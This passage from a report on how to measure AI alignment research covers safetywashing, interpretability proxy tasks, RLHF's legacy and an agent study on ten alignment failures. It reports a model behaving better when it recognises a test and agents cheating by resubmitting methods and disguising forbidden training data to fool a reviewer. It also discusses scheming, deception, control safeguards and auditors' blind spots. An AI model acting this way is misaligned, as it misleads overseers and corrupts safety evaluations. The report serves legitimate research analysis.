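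Ngo's account of how a good scientist works is attractive, but it doesn't help a funder identify good scientists. If 50 junior researchers make 50 different bets, each trusting their own judgement, the funder still has to choose between them. Another participant noted that when research is hard to verify, most people have to rely on the few who claim they can verify it. Rejecting metrics could therefore make the field more dependent on senior opinion, which Ngo didn't want either.

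Marks's example of the atomic bomb is also weaker than it looks. The bomb confirmed what physicists already understood about the nucleus, but it doesn't show that anyone in 1900 could have discovered nuclear physics by trying to make larger explosions. Marks accepted that people may not know which problem an insight will solve until they have the insight.

The earlier model of an unbiased judge allowed only for random error, but Ngo was worried about a repeatable score that measures the wrong thing. In that model, the noisy signal for conceptual work had a correlation of 0.45 with the work's true value. A perfectly repeatable score with the same correlation would be no better as a guide. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how closely the scores correlate with safety.

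### Scores, capability and models that recognise a test

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. They reduced each model's results on ordinary capability tests to a single number, then compared that number with its safety scores. On many safety benchmarks, more capable models scored higher. A developer could raise those scores by building a more capable model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and his colleagues called "safetywashing".

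Such a correlation makes the score a poor measure of what safety researchers have contributed. The benchmark could still be relevant to safety, since a more capable model may make fewer false statements. The models in that study are old, but Desai and colleagues' 2026 result on the bias benchmark BBQ suggests that the problem persists.

More recent models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a misalignment score of 0 per cent. When researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to awareness of evaluation, the score rose to 8 per cent. The first score alone would have made the model seem safer than it was, and repeating the test would not have corrected this.

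Several people who commented on Marks's proposal expected this to get worse. One said that auditors can expose today's model organisms just by questioning them, because these models are bad at keeping secrets, and doubted that questioning would work on the systems that matter most. Another wouldn't trust a new model even if auditors had found every planted flaw in earlier ones, because a misaligned system might exploit the auditors' remaining blind spots.

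Research on AI control, which tries to stop misaligned systems from causing harm, has an advantage in measuring progress. Researchers test safeguards by simulating a misaligned model that tries to get past them. One commenter thought control researchers were more likely to have a usable measure once truly dangerous systems exist, but that their advantage was smaller for now. A good control score still wouldn't show that the system was aligned.

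### Interpretability and proxy tasks

In December 2025 interpretability researchers had a similar dispute within their field. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and would work directly on problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI. The team would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that researchers can run now and hope will stand in for a distant goal. The team also urged more researchers in companies and universities to do the same. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained the decision with case studies that had changed his mind about how such work could have an impact.

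The best argument for proxy tasks is that people who study the inside of a model can easily fool themselves. They may find a pattern that seems meaningful and build an elegant explanation on it. The explanation is harder to dismiss if it lets them do something that simpler methods can't. Marks made this argument in 2026, adding that many interpretability researchers considered their field full of shoddy work and illusory progress.

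A critic of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that it is nearly impossible to say in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. The critic thought it would have been even worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes the ambitious approach as a bet that full understanding will eventually prove useful in ways nobody can specify beforehand.

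Leo Gao, who published a defence of the ambitious approach that month, gave a more specific reason: understanding a model's workings is most useful when two explanations of its behaviour predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if the model were scheming. For example, no proxy task based on cases people can check could distinguish the Alignment Research Center's direct translator from its human simulator.

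Gao's argument is more useful to a funder than the one about Newton, because Gao says when measurable tasks will fail. Newton also spent years on alchemy, and a funder in his lifetime would have struggled to tell which of his obscure projects would succeed. But Gao doesn't show that full understanding is achievable. If it isn't, researchers would do better with partial methods they can at least compare.

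*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction, but its central criticism is that the team never explained how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result suggests a partial answer, since a fairly simple interpretability technique showed that a test was misleading. However, researchers already suspected that test, and they would need some other way to find a misleading test that nobody doubted.

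The Google DeepMind team's account is unusually clear evidence that researchers leave problems whose solutions are hard to judge. But the team said it wanted measurable feedback to guide its own research, and it didn't describe pressure from employers or reviewers. Its choice was evaluability bias if it gave that feedback more weight than it deserved, and the two sides dispute whether it did.

### When alignment work improves the product

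In August 2026 Ngo returned to the subject in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, a critical history of the field. He argued that alignment researchers had come to justify almost any engineering by the effects they hoped it would have, and that this had led them to help the three leading AI companies build more capable systems. He uses "pessimization" to mean a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals.

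Ngo's central example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Some alignment researchers saw it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It produced measurable results. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. That comparison may exaggerate the gain, because the assessors were similar to the people whose preferences had been used to train the smaller model. Ngo thinks the technique also helped make ChatGPT usable, and that ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into AI. He says the better supervision methods that were supposed to follow mostly never appeared.

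Human ratings were a reasonable guide to whether people liked a model's answers. If Ngo is right, the mistake was treating better ratings as progress on supervising superhuman systems. People would then have substituted an attribute they could easily measure for the one they cared about. Evaluability bias could cause that mistake, but a company with a product to sell had enough reason to fund the work even without the bias.

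Marks, who by then led Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (the supervision of AI work that people can't easily check), disagreed with much of this. He defended studying human feedback first, arguing that researchers who skip the simple method can't tell whether a complicated one, such as debate, adds anything. He accused Ngo of glamorising work that outsiders can't follow and of overrating people's ability to recognise real progress by argument alone, which leaves them open to intellectual fads. He was willing to consider that work like his own had made the world less safe, but wanted the benefits counted too. Ngo answered that this would require comparing what happened with imaginary histories, which nobody can do reliably.

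That answer is honest, but it weakens his conclusion. If nobody can estimate what would have happened without this work, Ngo can show that the justifications for it were suspiciously convenient, but he can't show that the work did more harm than good.

The two men disagree less about experiments than they first seem to. Ngo praised Owain Evans, whose group ran the insecure-code experiment, and several other researchers who had investigated surprising behaviour in trained models. He objected to asking only whether a method works, because the answer gives so little information. The insecure-code experiment is measurable work in this report's sense, but Evans's group did not run it to improve a benchmark.

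Another reader gave a practical reason to favour problems that are hard to see. Companies will eventually fix any fault obvious enough to hurt them, so a safety researcher who fixes it sooner adds little, whereas an obscure problem benefits from every extra year of thought. Daniel Dewey had made a similar argument from neglect when he supported funding for MIRI. Someone else objected that a company can start work on a problem long before it is obvious enough for the world to wait for a solution, so extra work on visible problems would still be valuable.

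Jan Kulveit described how avoiding such work had hurt his own group, Alignment of Complex Systems in Prague. In early 2023 its members discussed ways to get more out of language models, including giving them space to reason in writing. They published nothing about these ideas and worked on a theory of agents made up of other agents. He believed that pursuing the ideas would have made the group larger and better known. Instead, he said, it had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026. This is one person's guess about what would have happened, but when a group decides not to publish something, funders have no output to judge.

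### Ten failures for AI agents to fix

Also in August 2026, an Anthropic study tested AI agents on alignment problems that already have scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would correct ten known failures in small language models.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
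|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data the model is processing |
| Power seeking | Acting covertly or harmfully for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Stating what the model has shown it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
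| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly |
| Reward hacking | Satisfying a stand-in for what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Closing 60, 30 and 15 per cent of three gaps gives an overall score of 30 per cent, while closing 80, 80 and 0 per cent gives zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

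Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading each other's results as they went. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to use benchmark data, and another AI system checked their code.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison on Petri, a tool that places a model in simulated adversarial conversations. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

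This is good evidence that researchers can be guided by several different scores together when a single score would mislead them. Chen and colleagues also found that Petri results improved as the benchmark scores rose, which is roughly what Marks would want from a progress metric. But all of these tests check for the same visible faults, and none shows what would happen with a capable system that behaved well only during testing. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements lasted through further extensive training on other tasks.

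### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

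Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the agents could learn from every attempt, while the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so part of it is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of two points, the highest score would typically be about five points too high. The best of four human ideas, with each score averaged over three training runs, would be only about one point too high. The researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field.

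A second experiment tested whether the agents needed an experienced person to tell them where to begin. The team started each of 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that the agents didn't need this guidance on these problems. Both groups had read the human literature first, though, and relied on it heavily. About 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy built on one known approach.

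Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents disguised forbidden training data so that the reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result, but they show how a score can become misleading when agents try to raise it, even if it measures the right thing.

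In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version had an alignment score of 65 per cent on Petri, against 72 per cent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Petri had been an independent check in the main study, but in this trial Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly and picked the best of more than 50 attempts, so the small gap between the two models may be misleading.

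### Who benefits from cheaper experiments

If agents can do this work for $4 an hour, the field might put even more of its effort into measurable problems. In the earlier model, measurable effort has a fourfold advantage in building a researcher's reputation. That advantage would become fortyfold if agents made measurable effort ten times as productive and judges didn't adjust.

Employers probably would adjust, because a benchmark gain is weak evidence of a candidate's ability when everyone can rent the same agents. Suppose the agents reduced the standard deviation in the true value of candidates' measurable work from 1 to 0.25. With the same error as before, the weight on that evidence would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, the same as for conceptual work. Employers would then have good reason to look for signs of original thinking, which fits what some hiring managers told MATS about future demand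 for Connectors.

A funder that wants results has less reason to adjust. It would get far more measured improvement for its money than before, while a year of conceptual work would cost about the same. Conceptual proposals would look expensive by comparison, even if everyone valued the work as much as before.

Agents also need people to supply the scores. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks, agents to find promising methods, and people to refine them. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor to test in weaker models. Others may appear only when a system works by itself for days. Someone has to notice such a failure and define what counts as an instance of it. That work is partly conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, and automation makes it more valuable. Automation does much less for questions that nobody knows how to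 turn into a test, including many in agent foundations.

Developers could let agents work on these questions too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may be dangerous even if the agents aren't attempting sabotage. The research could look convincing but contain serious mistakes that neither people nor agents detect, so developers would wrongly believe that they had aligned the next system. Chen and colleagues cite this danger as one reason for choosing problems where methods are evaluated with benchmarks rather than human opinion. If other developers are equally careful, they will have a sound reason to direct most automated research towards problems that can be scored, and the gap between this work and work that can't be scored will grow.

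Anthropic hopes that automation will leave its researchers more time for vague and risky problems. But the large AI companies already had long backlogs of experiments in 2024, and their researchers could easily spend the extra time on those. Ngo also objects that agents good at alignment research will be good at making AI more capable. If they speed up both, conceptual researchers may have fewer years to finish their work, even with more help.
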